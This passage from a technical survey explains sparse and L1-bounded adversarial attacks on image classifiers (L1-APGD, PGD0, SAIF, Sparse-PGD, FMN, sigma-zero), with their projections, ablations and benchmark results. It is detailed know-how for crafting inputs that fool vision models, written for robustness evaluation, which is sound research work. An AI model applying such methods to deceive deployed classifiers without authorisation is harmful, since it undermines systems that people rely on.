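Square Attack proposes changes to random square patches and keeps those that bring the model closer to an error. The original version, designed for other norms, creates a perturbation of the allowed size and clips it to the box, which works poorly for L1. Croce and Hein instead triple the proposed perturbation and project it exactly onto the allowed set. The projection also makes the perturbation sparser.

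The next table shows the percentage of images each model still classifies correctly after each part of the ensemble and after the whole ensemble. The last model is a defence that obscures its gradients.

| Model trained against | L1-APGD, cross-entropy | L1-APGD, logit ratio | Both L1-APGD attacks | Fast Adaptive Boundary | L1-Square | L1-AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 attacks | 60.8 | 60.8 | 60.3 | 65.9 | 71.8 | 60.3 |
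| L1, L2 and L∞ attacks | 48.6 | 47.4 | 46.5 | 53.5 | 63.5 | 46.5 |
| L2 attacks | 25.5 | 26.3 | 24.2 | 30.3 | 50.3 | 24.0 |
| L∞ attacks | 6.1 | 6.7 | 4.9 | 13.0 | 28.0 | 4.9 |
| Obscured gradients | 32.2 | 33.4 | 27.2 | 78.6 | 20.2 | 16.9 |

Across the 11 models without obscured gradients, using both losses lowered accuracy by 0.1 to 3.4 points compared with the better loss alone. Adding the Fast Adaptive Boundary and Square attacks lowered it by at most another 0.3 points, but these two attacks account for most of the queries. An image that survives every attack requires about 9,000 queries, only 2,000 of which come from the two L1-APGD attacks.

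The Square Attack's random search reduced accuracy to 20.2% on the defence with obscured gradients, while the Fast Adaptive Boundary attack barely lowered it from the clean accuracy of 79.4%. The Square Attack is therefore worth its share of the ensemble's computation on this defence, which would otherwise have looked considerably more robust than it is.

For a harder comparison, Croce and Hein tested L1-AutoAttack against the combined results of five attacks outside its ensemble, which together had more than twice its total budget. L1-AutoAttack did better on seven of the 12 models, tied on one and was at most 0.7 points worse on the other four. It also showed that some models were much less robust than their creators had claimed, including one whose L1-robust accuracy fell from the reported 59.6% to 7.6%.

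### Results from 2026

More recent tests on undefended models mostly confirm L1-APGD's advantage over SLIDE. Shirian and colleagues ran both attacks once for 100 steps. With a budget of 4 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, L1-APGD succeeded on 96% to 97.5% of the images, 4 to 8 percentage points more than SLIDE. With a budget of 20 on an ImageNet ResNet-50, L1-APGD succeeded on 89.0% of the images and SLIDE on 86.3%.

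On a vision transformer, however, L1-APGD succeeded on only 63.5% of the images and SLIDE on 71.1%. The search seems to be at fault, because L1-APGD's success rate rose to 78.75% when Shirian and colleagues forbade large changes to single values, a restriction that can only shrink the set of allowed perturbations. Restarts can find some of the perturbations that a single run misses. On 700 images attacked on the ResNet-50, increasing the number of runs from one to five raised L1-APGD's success rate from 88.7% to 92.4%.

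L1-APGD also has to run again for every new budget. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, avoided this with a minimum-norm version that keeps the exact projection and sparse steps but adjusts the radius for each image. The radius shrinks towards the size of the best perturbation after a success and grows after a failure. They combined this attack with the primal-dual attack and another minimum-norm method, and chose how many queries each attack gets by testing on 17 models.

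On 13 other models, Scionis and colleagues scored the combination by how close its curve of accuracy against budget came to the best curve their whole pool of attacks could produce. With 4,000 queries per image, it matched or beat L1-AutoAttack on eight models, and with 12,000 it did so on all 13. The new version of L1-APGD used 9,000 of those 12,000 queries. The margins were small: the combination scored 98.3% to 99.2%, and L1-AutoAttack scored 96.3% to 99.2%. They had to estimate L1-AutoAttack's curve by running it at ten budgets and drawing straight lines between the results, which may have affected its score slightly.

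## Gradient ascent with a fixed number of pixels

L1-APGD limits the total size of the changes, so it may still spread them over many pixels. An attacker who may change at most k pixels, each by any amount, can instead run projected gradient descent on the set of images that meet this limit. This set isn't convex, but projecting onto it is simpler than projecting onto the intersection of the L1 ball and the box.

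### Projecting onto k pixels

Suppose a gradient step proposes to change pixel i of a grey image by vᵢ, and let cᵢ be that change after clipping to the valid range. The projection has to restore all but k pixels to their original values. Restoring pixel i adds vᵢ² to the squared distance from the proposed image, while keeping its clipped change adds only (vᵢ − cᵢ)². Keeping the pixel therefore saves

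φᵢ = vᵢ² − (vᵢ − cᵢ)²

Croce and Hein show that in the nearest allowed image, the k pixels with the largest φ take their clipped values and the rest take their original values. Each φ depends on only one pixel, so the attack just has to compute and sort the φ values. For a colour image, the attack sums φ over each pixel's three channels and keeps or restores the whole pixel.

Here is the calculation for three pixels with k = 1.

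| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed change v | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Room to change | 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.0 |
| Clipped change c | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Cost of restoring, v² | 0.81 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| Cost of clipping, (v − c)² | 0.49 | 0 | 0 |
| Saving φ | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.16 |

The exact projection keeps pixel 1, even though that pixel can rise by only 0.2. Clipping first and then keeping the largest change would keep pixel 2 instead, producing an image slightly further from the proposed one, at a squared distance of 0.97 rather than 0.90.

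### PGD₀

PGD₀ repeats a gradient step and this projection, which is written P_k:

x_next = P_k( x + η · ∇L / ‖∇L‖₁ )

L is the cross-entropy loss. Dividing the gradient by its L1 norm makes the absolute values of the proposed changes sum to η, regardless of the gradient's size. Unlike SLIDE or L1-APGD, PGD₀ uses the whole gradient in its step, and the projection then determines which pixels change.

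In their 2019 tests, Croce and Hein ran PGD₀ for 20 iterations with 10 restarts, separately for each of ten pixel budgets. On MNIST, it was the strongest attack they compared when four or more pixels could be changed. On CIFAR-10, it beat SparseFool and came close to CornerSearch, their black-box attack. For a single budget, PGD₀ took 0.06 seconds per image on MNIST and 0.19 seconds on CIFAR-10. CornerSearch took 9.8 and 3.6 seconds, but it covers all budgets in one run.

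PGD₀ did less well on larger images. When allowed to change 100 of the 50,176 pixels in a Restricted ImageNet picture, it succeeded on 39.3% of the images, compared with 49.4% for SparseFool and 64.0% for CornerSearch. It was also weak against an MNIST model trained to resist L∞ attacks. With a limit of 15 pixels, it left 60.0% of the digits correctly classified, while CornerSearch left none.

### Why PGD₀ gets stuck

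Each projection restores every pixel outside the chosen k to its original value, so a new pixel can enter the set only if a single step gives it a larger φ than one of the current pixels. Suppose k is 1, pixel A has already risen by 0.5 and now has a slope of zero, and each gradient step raises pixel B by 0.2. If both have enough room for these changes, φ is 0.25 for A and 0.04 for B, so the projection restores B. Three such steps would raise B by 0.6 in total, enough for it to replace A, but PGD₀ undoes each step's change to B before taking the next.

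A larger step can get B selected but may remove a useful pixel. If the step proposes to raise B by 3 and B can rise by only 0.5, B's φ is 2.75, while A's is still 0.25. B then replaces A even if changing A brought the image close to the decision boundary, because φ depends on the size of the proposed change, not on how much that change contributes to the loss.

The nearest allowed image may also be a poor attack. Suppose the loss is linear and the proposed changes in the table came from slopes of 9, 5 and 4 with a step size of 0.1. The exact projection raises pixel 1 by 0.2, which increases the loss by 1.8, the smallest increase of the three options. Raising pixel 2 by 0.5 would increase the loss by 2.5, and raising pixel 3 by its full 1.0 would increase it by 4.

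Multiplying the step size by ten fixes this, because φ becomes 3.56, 5.64 and 7 and the projection keeps pixel 3. For very large steps, φ is roughly proportional to the slope times the room, which is the predicted increase in the loss. This may be why PGD₀ works best with steps that look far too large. For adversarial training, Croce and Hein set η to about 118, which averages 0.04 per colour value in a CIFAR-10 image but gives much larger changes to the values with the steepest slopes.

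### Separating the choice of pixels from the size of the changes: SAIF

Another approach is to write the perturbation as a product, δ = p ⊙ m, where p holds a magnitude for every colour value, m is a mask and ⊙ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A 0 in the mask turns off a change but leaves its magnitude in p, so the attack can set the magnitude before applying the change.

*SAIF* (Imtiaz, Kohler and colleagues, 2022) uses this product for attacks that are both sparse and faint. It caps each magnitude at ε and lets the mask take any values between 0 and 1 that add up to at most k. This replaces the limit on the number of nonzero mask entries with a limit on the mask's L1 norm, which makes the set of allowed masks convex. The mask has a separate entry for each colour channel, so k limits features rather than pixels.

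SAIF updates each part with a Frank–Wolfe step towards the best allowed point under the current gradient. For the mask, that point has a 1 at the k features where switching on the stored change would help most, and a 0 everywhere else. For the magnitudes, it has +ε or −ε at every feature, depending on the sign of the gradient. The fraction of the way that SAIF moves at iteration t is

η_t = 1 / (2^r · √(t + 1))

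where r starts at its previous value and increases until the step improves the objective. SAIF needs no projection, because a point between two allowed masks is itself an allowed mask. A feature can also gain weight gradually over several iterations, which PGD₀ doesn't permit.

The relaxed mask doesn't guarantee that at most k features change, though. With k = 2, a point halfway between the masks (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) has four entries of 0.5, which add up to 2 but change all four features. Later steps shrink an entry that is no longer selected but never make it exactly zero. Unless the same k features rank highest in every iteration, the attack therefore has to round the mask at the end so that at most k features change. The objective also constrains p but not x + δ, so with a large ε the attacked image can leave the box.

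Imtiaz and colleagues tested SAIF on 5,000 ImageNet images with up to 100 iterations. SAIF fooled both Inception-v3 and ResNet-50 on every image when it could change at most 100 of 268,203 features, with no effective limit on the size of each change. SparseFool succeeded on 32.1% of images against Inception-v3 and 17.8% against ResNet-50, and PGD₀ on 5.7% and 12.3%. SAIF took an average of 15 seconds per image, compared with 20 for SparseFool and 1.46 for PGD₀. Replacing the cross-entropy loss with Carlini and Wagner's lowered SAIF's success rate from 100% to 97.8% in a targeted attack on Inception-v3 with 600 features.

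Counting features puts PGD₀ at a disadvantage because it always selects whole pixels, and 100 features make up only 33 complete pixels. This can hardly explain a gap of nearly 90 percentage points, but the ranking did not hold in later tests by other researchers, who allowed PGD₀ many more iterations.

### How Sparse-PGD works

Zhong and Liu (2024), in *Sparse-PGD*, keep SAIF's product but return to a mask of zeros and ones, with one entry per pixel. The mask comes from a list of continuous scores. Each iteration has five steps:

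1. Compute g, the gradient of the cross-entropy loss with respect to δ.
2. Move the magnitudes by α in the direction of the gradient's sign, then clip them so that x + p stays in the box.
3. Move the scores a distance β along their own gradient.
4. Set the mask to 1 for the k pixels with the highest scores and to 0 for the rest.
5. If the mask has been the same for three iterations and the model still classifies the image correctly, replace the scores with random ones.

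The mask already limits the number of pixels, so the only constraint on the magnitudes is a separate range for each value, as in an L∞ attack. Zhong and Liu therefore use the sign steps that are standard for L∞. With the default α of 0.25, a colour value can go from black to white in four iterations.

The scores are harder to update because the fourth step has no useful gradient. A small change to a score usually leaves the top k as they were, so the slope of the mask is zero almost everywhere. Zhong and Liu use the top-k step to build the attacked image but leave it out when they compute the gradient. For pixel i with score sᵢ, this gives

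gradient of sᵢ = σ′(sᵢ) · (sum over the three channels of g · p)

where σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and σ′ is its slope. The product g · p is the predicted effect of the stored change on the loss. Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack ranks pixels by a similar product, but it can only remove them. Sparse-PGD computes the product for every pixel, including those it isn't changing at the moment.

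The scores also persist from one iteration to the next, so a pixel outside the mask can accumulate small gains that PGD₀ would discard each time. Suppose pixel A is in the mask with a constant score of 1.0, and pixel B is outside it with a score that starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.25 per iteration. B reaches 0.65, then 0.9, then 1.15, and replaces A on the third iteration.

The mask can still stop changing too early. The sigmoid preserves the order of the scores, but its slope falls from 0.25 at a score of 0 to less than 0.01 at 5, so very high and very low scores respond weakly to the gradient. The mask also stays the same until one score overtakes another. The random restart in the fifth step gets the attack unstuck by replacing the scores, and it keeps the magnitudes found so far.

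### Masked and unmasked gradients

The second step has two versions. The masked version multiplies the gradient by the mask, so only the magnitudes of the k chosen pixels change. The result is the true gradient, since the other magnitudes have no effect on the image. With 20 pixels on CIFAR-10, this version updates at most 60 of the 3,072 values per iteration.

The unmasked version updates all pixels. Zhong and Liu weight the gradient by σ(s) instead of by the mask, but σ(s) is always positive and the step uses only the gradient's sign, so the weight has no effect. Given the same image, mask and magnitudes, the two versions therefore change the chosen pixels identically and differ only in what they do to the others.

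That difference affects which pixels can enter the mask later. Suppose brightening pixel B would raise the loss, but its stored magnitude is −0.3 from the random start. With the masked gradient, the magnitude stays at −0.3 while B is outside the mask, so the product g · p is negative and B's score falls. With the unmasked gradient, the magnitude goes to −0.05 and then to 0.2, and B's score starts to rise once the magnitude is positive.

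The unmasked gradient also has a weakness, because it measures B's slope in an image where B hasn't changed. It may therefore push B's magnitude to the edge of the box even when such a large change doesn't work. The masked gradient adjusts only changes that are in the image. Zhong and Liu describe the masked version as better at exploitation and the unmasked version as better at exploration, and they run both when they evaluate a model.

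### What each part contributes

Zhong and Liu tested the parts of the masked version separately by attacking a CIFAR-10 network trained against L1 attacks, changing at most 20 pixels per image. The table shows how many images the network still classified correctly as they added each part.

| Attack | Images still correct |
|---|---|
| PGD₀ without restarts | 49.4% |
| Separate magnitude and mask | 58.0% |
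| With continuous scores added | 33.9% |
| With random restarts of the scores added | 18.1% |

Splitting the perturbation on its own weakened the attack, so the product is useful only together with the continuous scores. The restarts account for almost 16 percentage points, which is a lot for a step that ignores the gradient. PGD₀ also does better with restarts. In the main tests, it used five restarts, along with runs aimed at nine wrong classes, and left 37.1% of images correctly classified on the same network. This is close to the 33.9% that Sparse-PGD reached without restarts.

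The exact settings have little effect on accuracy when the attack has 10,000 iterations. Accuracy stayed between 18.1% and 19.6% when α varied from 1/16 to 1, and between 18.1% and 21.0% when β varied by the same factor. Restarting after one unchanged iteration worked as well as waiting for three, and waiting for ten raised the accuracy only to 18.5%.

### Results with 20 pixels

Zhong and Liu compared the white-box attacks on the full CIFAR-10 test set with 20 pixels. The table gives the percentage of images that six of their models still classified correctly.

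| Model | SparseFool | PGD₀ | SAIF | Sparse-PGD, masked | Sparse-PGD, unmasked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 17.5 | 0.4 | 3.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Trained against L∞ attacks | 54.5 | 21.4 | 42.7 | 9.1 | 14.6 |
| Trained against L2 attacks | 55.0 | 17.2 | 48.0 | 6.3 | 5.8 |
| Trained against L1 attacks | 65.4 | 39.8 | 55.6 | 17.9 | 18.8 |
| Trained against PGD₀ | 62.8 | 56.0 | 47.9 | 9.9 | 21.6 |
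| Trained against Sparse-PGD | 88.3 | 86.1 | 84.9 | 84.6 | 81.7 |

Both versions of Sparse-PGD beat the older attacks on every model in the table, by more than 20 points on the L1-trained model. The comparison is somewhat unfair to SparseFool. It doesn't accept a pixel budget, so Zhong and Liu cut its perturbations to 20 pixels afterwards.

PGD₀ beat SAIF on the first four models, whereas Imtiaz and colleagues had found the opposite. But PGD₀ had up to 15,000 iterations per image here and SAIF had up to 3,000, so some of the difference may come from the extra computation. Each version of Sparse-PGD had 10,000 iterations.

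The masked version usually did better, sometimes by a wide margin. With 10 pixels on the undefended model, it left 0.5% of the images correctly classified, compared with 7.7% for the unmasked version. In the 20-pixel tests, the unmasked version was never better by more than 2.9 percentage points. It could still be worth running if it succeeds on images where the masked version fails, but Zhong and Liu combine both versions with a random search, so their combined results don't show how many such images there are.

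SAIF beat Sparse-PGD in one of Zhong and Liu's tests, although they write that Sparse-PGD always performs best among the white-box attacks. The test used a budget of 200 pixels against a ResNet-34 trained against Sparse-PGD on ImageNet-100, a version of ImageNet with 100 classes. The model still classified 69.0% of the images correctly under SAIF, compared with 77.8% under the better version of Sparse-PGD. Training against Sparse-PGD may have taught the model to resist that attack in particular. The model trained against PGD₀ is a clearer example of this, with 56.0% accuracy under PGD₀ and 9.9% under masked Sparse-PGD.

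On 1,000 images and the hardest of the six CIFAR-10 models, Sparse-PGD took 42 minutes with the masked gradient and 45 with the unmasked one. SAIF took 122 minutes and PGD₀ took 750. SAIF and PGD₀ were both roughly ten times slower per iteration than Sparse-PGD, although all three attacks need one gradient per iteration, so the timings probably depend as much on the code as on the methods.

### Few iterations

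An attack used during training must be fast because it runs on every batch. Zhong and Liu varied the number of iterations from 20 to 10,000, allowing the attacks to change 20 pixels on CIFAR-10 and 200 on ImageNet-100. Below about 1,000 iterations, Sparse-PGD was much stronger than Sparse-RS, a random search that uses no gradients, on the undefended models and on those trained against L1, L2 or L∞ attacks. However, Sparse-PGD uses two queries per iteration and Sparse-RS uses one, so Sparse-PGD gets twice as many queries when the two are compared at equal iterations.

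Zhong and Liu trained CIFAR-10 networks on examples from 20 iterations of Sparse-PGD, using TRADES, a training method that penalises a model for changing its prediction under attack. Their best network classified 61.7% of the images correctly when their strongest combination of attacks could change 20 pixels, compared with 4.5% for a network trained with TRADES and PGD₀.

Much of that gap comes from the number of pixels the attacks could change during training. The network that scored 61.7% was trained with 120 pixels, six times as many as in the test. Training with 20 pixels, the same number as in the test, gave 34.0%, still far above the PGD₀ result. Training with 200 pixels gave 55.5%.

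Some settings that had little effect over 10,000 iterations mattered much more over 20. Restarting after ten unchanged iterations instead of three raised the trained network's accuracy under attack from 51.7% to 61.7%, presumably because frequent restarts leave a short attack too few iterations to improve on any one set of pixels.

The choice of gradient mattered even more. Networks trained with only the masked gradient reached 41.5%, and those trained with only the unmasked gradient reached 39.4%. Alternating between the two every five epochs gave 51.5%, and choosing one at random for each batch gave 61.7%. This is the best evidence that the two gradients find different perturbations, since a model that learns to resist one kind evidently remains vulnerable to others.

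### Groups of pixels

Zhong and Liu also adapt Sparse-PGD to limit the number of rows, columns, square patches or other shapes that change. Each score then belongs to a position where a shape can go, and the mask covers every pixel under the k highest-scoring positions. To update a position's score, the attack sums the mask gradients of all the pixels the shape would cover there. Overlapping shapes can waste some of the budget, but with fewer than five 3 × 3 patches on a CIFAR-10 image, covering the same pixels required, on average, more than 95% as many patches as the attack used. On an undefended CIFAR-10 network, the masked version left 1.0% of the images correctly classified when it could change one row, 1.9% with two 3 × 3 patches and 1.7% with one 5 × 5 patch. LOAP, an existing white-box patch attack, left 4.5% and 2.3% in the two patch tests. Patches need much smaller steps than scattered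 pixels do. Under attack with one 5 × 5 patch, a network trained against scattered changes classified 26.7% of the images correctly with α = 0.0125 and 58.1% with the usual α = 0.25.

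## Searching for the smallest number of changes

Minimum-norm attacks search for the smallest number of pixel changes that fools the classifier in a single run. Sparse-PGD needs a pixel budget before it starts, so finding the smallest budget that works for one CIFAR-10 image would take about ten runs, even with a binary search over the 1,024 pixels.

### Following the boundary inwards

Most gradient attacks start at the original image and move until the model errs. In *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*, Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) start from an image that the model already puts in another class and move towards the original. In their tests, the starting point was the nearest such image in the dataset, measured by L2 distance. A binary search of at most ten steps along the line between the two images then finds a point near the decision boundary.

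From there, the Brendel–Bethge attack follows the boundary. At the current image x′, it computes the margin m and its gradient b, then chooses the step s that solves this problem:

minimise ‖x′ + s − x‖₀, subject to b·s = −m, ‖s‖₂² ≤ r, and every value of x′ + s in [0, 1]

The condition on b·s keeps the image on the boundary, to a linear approximation. (The paper prints it without the minus sign, which would double the margin instead of cancelling it.) The limit r, the attack's only parameter, keeps each step short enough for the approximation to be reasonable. Replacing L0 with another norm gives the L1, L2 and L∞ versions.

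When the attack minimizes the number of changed pixels, the limit on step length restricts which pixels it can restore in one step. With r = 0.25, one step can restore at most one pixel that is 0.5 from its original value, or 25 pixels that are each 0.1 away. It can't restore a pixel that is 0.8 away, and moving that pixel part of the way doesn't improve the objective because the count stays the same. However, unlike the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack, this one can change a pixel again after restoring it.

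The median perturbation changed 7 of the 3,072 colour values (0.228%) on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. It changed 6 pixels on a distilled MNIST model and 56 on an adversarially trained one. Brendel and colleagues ran the attack on each image five times and with a range of settings, so a single run would probably do somewhat worse.

The attack's results depend heavily on its starting point. Cinà and colleagues ran it both with and without a real misclassified image as the start. On one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, it succeeded on every image with such a start but on only 14.7% without one, because it often failed to find any starting point and stopped. On an adversarially trained MNIST model, both versions always succeeded, but the attack changed fewer pixels without a real starting image, with a median of 18 compared with 89.

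On large images, solving for the step greatly slows the L0 version of Brendel and colleagues' attack, although they write that it adds little to the running time. On an ImageNet ResNet-18, this version took 23 seconds per image for 100 iterations and 232 seconds for 1,000. σ-zero ran 1,000 iterations on the same network in 1.2 seconds with almost the same number of queries, so nearly all of the time must go into the solver rather than the network.

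### Adjusting the budget during the run

The Fast Minimum-Norm attack (FMN), from *Fast Minimum-norm Adversarial Attacks through Adaptive Norm Constraints*, avoids this solver. It is projected gradient descent with a budget ε that changes at every iteration:

- If the attack has not yet succeeded, ε becomes the current size of the perturbation plus m / ‖∇m‖, the estimated distance to the boundary if the margin were linear.
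- If it has succeeded before but the current image fails, ε grows by a factor of 1 + γ.
- If the current image succeeds, ε shrinks by a factor of 1 − γ, or to the size of the best perturbation so far if that is smaller.

The attack then takes a step of a chosen L2 length along the gradient and projects the result onto the new budget. The image therefore crosses the boundary repeatedly. Both γ and the step length decrease along a cosine curve, so the oscillations shrink.

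FMN works with four norms, and L0 suits it least. The distance estimate uses a dual norm, which the pixel count doesn't have. The count must also be a whole number. With ε = 10 and γ = 0.05, the rule for updating the budget gives 9.5 or 10.5, and the published algorithm doesn't specify how to round the result.

FMN's L0 projection keeps the ε entries with the largest absolute changes, then clips them to the valid pixel range. If a pixel is already white and the gradient step would brighten it by 0.9, more than any other pixel, FMN keeps that change and clips it to zero. This uses up one of the ε entries without changing the image. PGD₀'s exact projection would never select this pixel, because keeping it would not bring the result any closer to the point being projected.

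FMN also needs enough iterations to reach the boundary. Cinà and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 model trained against L1 attacks, counting every success regardless of how many features changed. It fooled the model on every image with 1,000 iterations, but on only 43.9% of images with 100.

Césaire and colleagues introduced a different approach in 2021, the Voting Folded Gaussian Attack. It adds random noise to selected input values and repeats the process until it finds a set of values that causes an error with a small perturbation. The noise follows a folded Gaussian distribution, which is the distribution of the absolute value of a normally distributed number. The attack stops early when it succeeds, and on one CIFAR-10 model it used an average of about 780 queries per image. But exploring the combinations takes a lot of memory, and the same test needed 11.7 gigabytes, compared with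 1.3 for FMN. On ImageNet, the attack exceeded the 40 gigabytes available until Cinà and colleagues reduced the number of images it processed at once.

### The smooth count in σ-zero

None of these attacks gives gradient descent a usable slope for the pixel count. σ-zero does, by replacing the count with a smooth function. It minimises

f(x + δ) + (1/d) · Σ δᵢ² / (δᵢ² + σ)

over perturbations that stay in the box. Here d is the number of features, and f is the margin when the margin is positive and zero otherwise, plus 1 if the model still classifies the image correctly.

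The formula comes from writing the count of non-zero entries as the sum of sign(δᵢ)², since each non-zero entry has a sign of −1 or 1. Cinà and colleagues approximate sign(δᵢ) by δᵢ / √(δᵢ² + σ) and square it. A smaller σ brings the result closer to the true count.

The slope of each term is 2σδ / (δ² + σ)². Setting the slope's derivative to zero shows that the slope peaks at δ = √(σ/3), where the term equals one quarter. The table uses the default of σ = 0.001.

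| Size of the change | Contribution to the count | Slope |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.001 | 2.0 |
| 0.01 | 0.091 | 16.5 |
| 0.018 | 0.25 | 20.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.909 | 1.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.989 | 0.07 |
| 0.8 | 0.998 | 0.004 |

The pull towards zero is strongest for a change of about 0.018, or five of the 256 brightness levels, and almost 300 times weaker for a change of 0.3. This is roughly right for counting changes, because reducing a change from 0.8 to 0.5 doesn't make a perturbation any sparser.

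Near zero, however, each term of the smooth count is about δ²/σ, which is a squared L2 penalty with a large weight. Its pull fades as a change approaches zero and vanishes at zero. Unlike an L1 penalty, the smooth count therefore does not hold unchanged features in place, and the first step changes every feature with a non-zero gradient. It also cannot bring a small change back to exactly zero, so the attack needs something else to produce exact zeros.

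### One iteration of σ-zero

Cinà and colleagues use a threshold τ for this. It starts at 0.3, and the step size η starts at 1 and falls along a cosine curve. Each iteration has four steps:

1. Compute the gradient of the objective and divide it by its largest absolute entry.
2. Move δ against this gradient, multiplied by η, and clip the image to the box.
3. Set every entry of δ smaller than τ to zero.
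4. If the model misclassifies the image, raise τ by 0.01·η. Otherwise lower τ by the same amount.

The attack returns the successful perturbation with the fewest non-zero entries. Step 3 leaves the entries it keeps at full size, as the hard-thresholding in the primal-dual attack does.

On the first iteration, δ is zero, so the smooth count has zero gradient and only the margin contributes. After step 1, the gradient's largest entry in magnitude is 1 or −1. With η = 1, the size of each feature's proposed change is the size of its gradient as a fraction of the largest. Step 3 removes changes smaller than 0.3, so a feature changes only if its gradient is at least 30% of the largest and it has room to move by at least 0.3.

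| Feature | Gradient, relative to the largest | Room to move | After clipping | After the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.35 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| D | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0 |

The attack excludes feature A, which has the largest gradient, because A is too close to the edge of its range. Each failure lowers τ by about 0.01 at this stage, so the attack can include A later if it keeps failing. After roughly ten failures, τ reaches 0.2, and after about 30 it reaches zero and no longer excludes any features.

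A feature that the threshold removes starts again from zero at the next iteration, so it has to move by at least τ in a single step to enter the perturbation. Smaller changes don't accumulate. PGD₀ has the same weakness. In σ-zero, this also limits how long the search can add features, because no feature can move by more than η in one step. Once η falls below τ, no new feature can enter until failures bring τ back down to η. If τ stayed at 0.3 and η followed the cosine curve all the way to zero, then after about 63% of the iterations the set of perturbed features could shrink but not grow.

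### Steps after a failure and after a success

While the model still classifies the image correctly, the margin determines almost all of the gradient. On CIFAR-10, the slope of the smooth count at a change of 0.3 is 0.07 divided by 3,072, or about 0.00002, so the count would outweigh the margin only for a feature with almost no effect on the classification.

After a success, f and its gradient are zero, so only the smooth count contributes to the step. The factor 1/d then has no effect, since step 1 rescales the gradient. σ-zero thus alternates between the two parts of the objective and doesn't need the search for a weight c that slows down the Carlini–Wagner and elastic-net attacks. The extra 1 in f never affects a step, because Cinà and colleagues set its gradient to zero. It only ensures that every misclassified image has a lower objective than any correctly classified one.

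For changes well above 0.03, the slope of the count is close to 2σ/δ³. After rescaling, the smallest remaining change therefore moves by η, and one twice as large moves by about η/8. The table shows a step after a success for three changes at two points in the run, with τ = 0.3.

| Change | Slope, relative to the largest | After a step with η = 0.1 | After a step with η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.25, then 0 | −0.65 |
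| 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.15, then 0 |
| 0.80 | 0.08 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Late in the run, when η is small, the attack removes the smallest change and barely affects the others. Early on, it overshoots, so the smallest change switches sign, if the feature's allowed range permits, while the middle one disappears. The next iteration may well fail, and the attack then uses the margin gradient to choose features again. This might help it try different sets of features before it keeps one.

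In its late steps, σ-zero removes features by size alone. This rule is cruder than the Carlini–Wagner L0 attack's, but σ-zero can use it because its removals aren't permanent. If removing a feature makes the attack fail, the next margin gradient can restore that feature, as long as the step size η is still large enough.

### What each part contributes

Cinà and colleagues removed one or more parts of the attack at a time and tested each version on two CIFAR-10 models. They label these models C10 and C5, but the results for the full attack match those for C3 and C4 elsewhere in the paper, so these are probably the two models trained against L1 attacks. The table gives the success rate at 50 features and the median number of changed features.

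| Version of σ-zero | First model, success | First model, median | Second model, success | Second model, median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 73.0% | 32 | 82.9% | 20 |
| Fixed τ | 71.7% | 32 | 79.8% | 21 |
| No gradient rescaling | 39.8% | 65 | 52.8% | 46 |
| Fixed τ and no rescaling | 13.2% | 505 | 32.8% | 144 |
| No threshold and no rescaling | 13.0% | 3,004 | 23.8% | 3,064 |
| No threshold | 13.0% | 3,070 | 23.8% | 3,068 |

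The attack needs the threshold to keep the number of changes small. Without it, the attack still fools both models on every image, but it changes nearly all of the 3,072 features, as expected from the vanishing slope at zero. The success rates in the last two rows, 13.0% and 23.8%, are the same at 10 features as at 50, so the successes are probably images that the models already misclassified before the attack.

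Rescaling the gradient matters almost as much, since removing it doubles the median number of changed features. The evidence for adjusting τ is weaker, although the paper calls every non-trivial part of the attack essential. With rescaling, fixing τ leaves the median unchanged on one model and raises it by one feature on the other. Adjusting τ seems to be mainly a safeguard, because a fixed τ performs very badly when the steps are poorly scaled.

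None of the versions leaves out the smooth count, although it is the attack's main innovation. Without it, the perturbation would stay the same after a success until the rising τ exceeded the smallest change and removed it. This would also search for a sparser perturbation, and might work nearly as well. The version with fixed τ shows that the smooth count can trim the perturbation without a rising threshold, but no test shows whether a rising threshold alone would be enough.

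### Sensitivity to the settings

Cinà and colleagues used the same settings on every model, and their tests suggest that this makes the attack only slightly less effective. They varied σ from 10⁻⁷ to 0.1 and the initial τ from 0 to 0.5, using 1,000 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

On the CIFAR-10 model, the median stayed at 12 or 13 features for every σ up to 0.01, and the success rate at 24 features stayed between 71.7% and 74.8%. At σ = 0.1, the success rate dropped to between about 66% and 70%. On the ImageNet model, the median was 5 or 6 features except at σ = 10⁻⁷, where it rose to 7. The initial τ had little effect on either model.

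The attack is named after σ, yet σ can vary by a factor of 100,000 with little effect because of how the algorithm uses it. After a success, the slopes are proportional to σ as long as the changes are much larger than √σ, and the rescaling then cancels σ out. Before a success, the margin dominates. At σ = 0.1, √σ is about 0.32, which is as large as many of the changes, so this proportionality fails. The drop at 10⁻⁷ may be due to rounding, because the slopes become very small differences between nearly equal numbers.

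The adjustment rate of τ, 0.01 by default, also made little difference at values up to 0.1. These tests didn't cover the initial step size, which determines how many features can enter at the start and how long new ones can keep entering.

The number of iterations matters more than any of these settings. With 100 iterations instead of 1,000, σ-zero still found an adversarial example for every image, but the median number of changed features rose from 32 to 43 on the harder L1-trained model and from 11 to 16 on a model trained against L∞ attacks. Going from 1,000 to 5,000 iterations brought a smaller gain, raising the success rate at 50 features on the L1-trained model from 73% to 76%.

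### Counting groups of pixels

σ-zero counts colour values one by one. Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi and colleagues (2025), in *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks*, smooth a count of groups instead. Their attack, ATOS, penalises

Σ over groups g of ( 1 − exp( −‖δ_g‖₂² / 2σ² ) )

where δ_g holds the changes in one group. A group can be a single colour value, the three values of a pixel, or all the values in a square window. In this formula σ is in the same units as the changes, so it plays the role of √σ in σ-zero.

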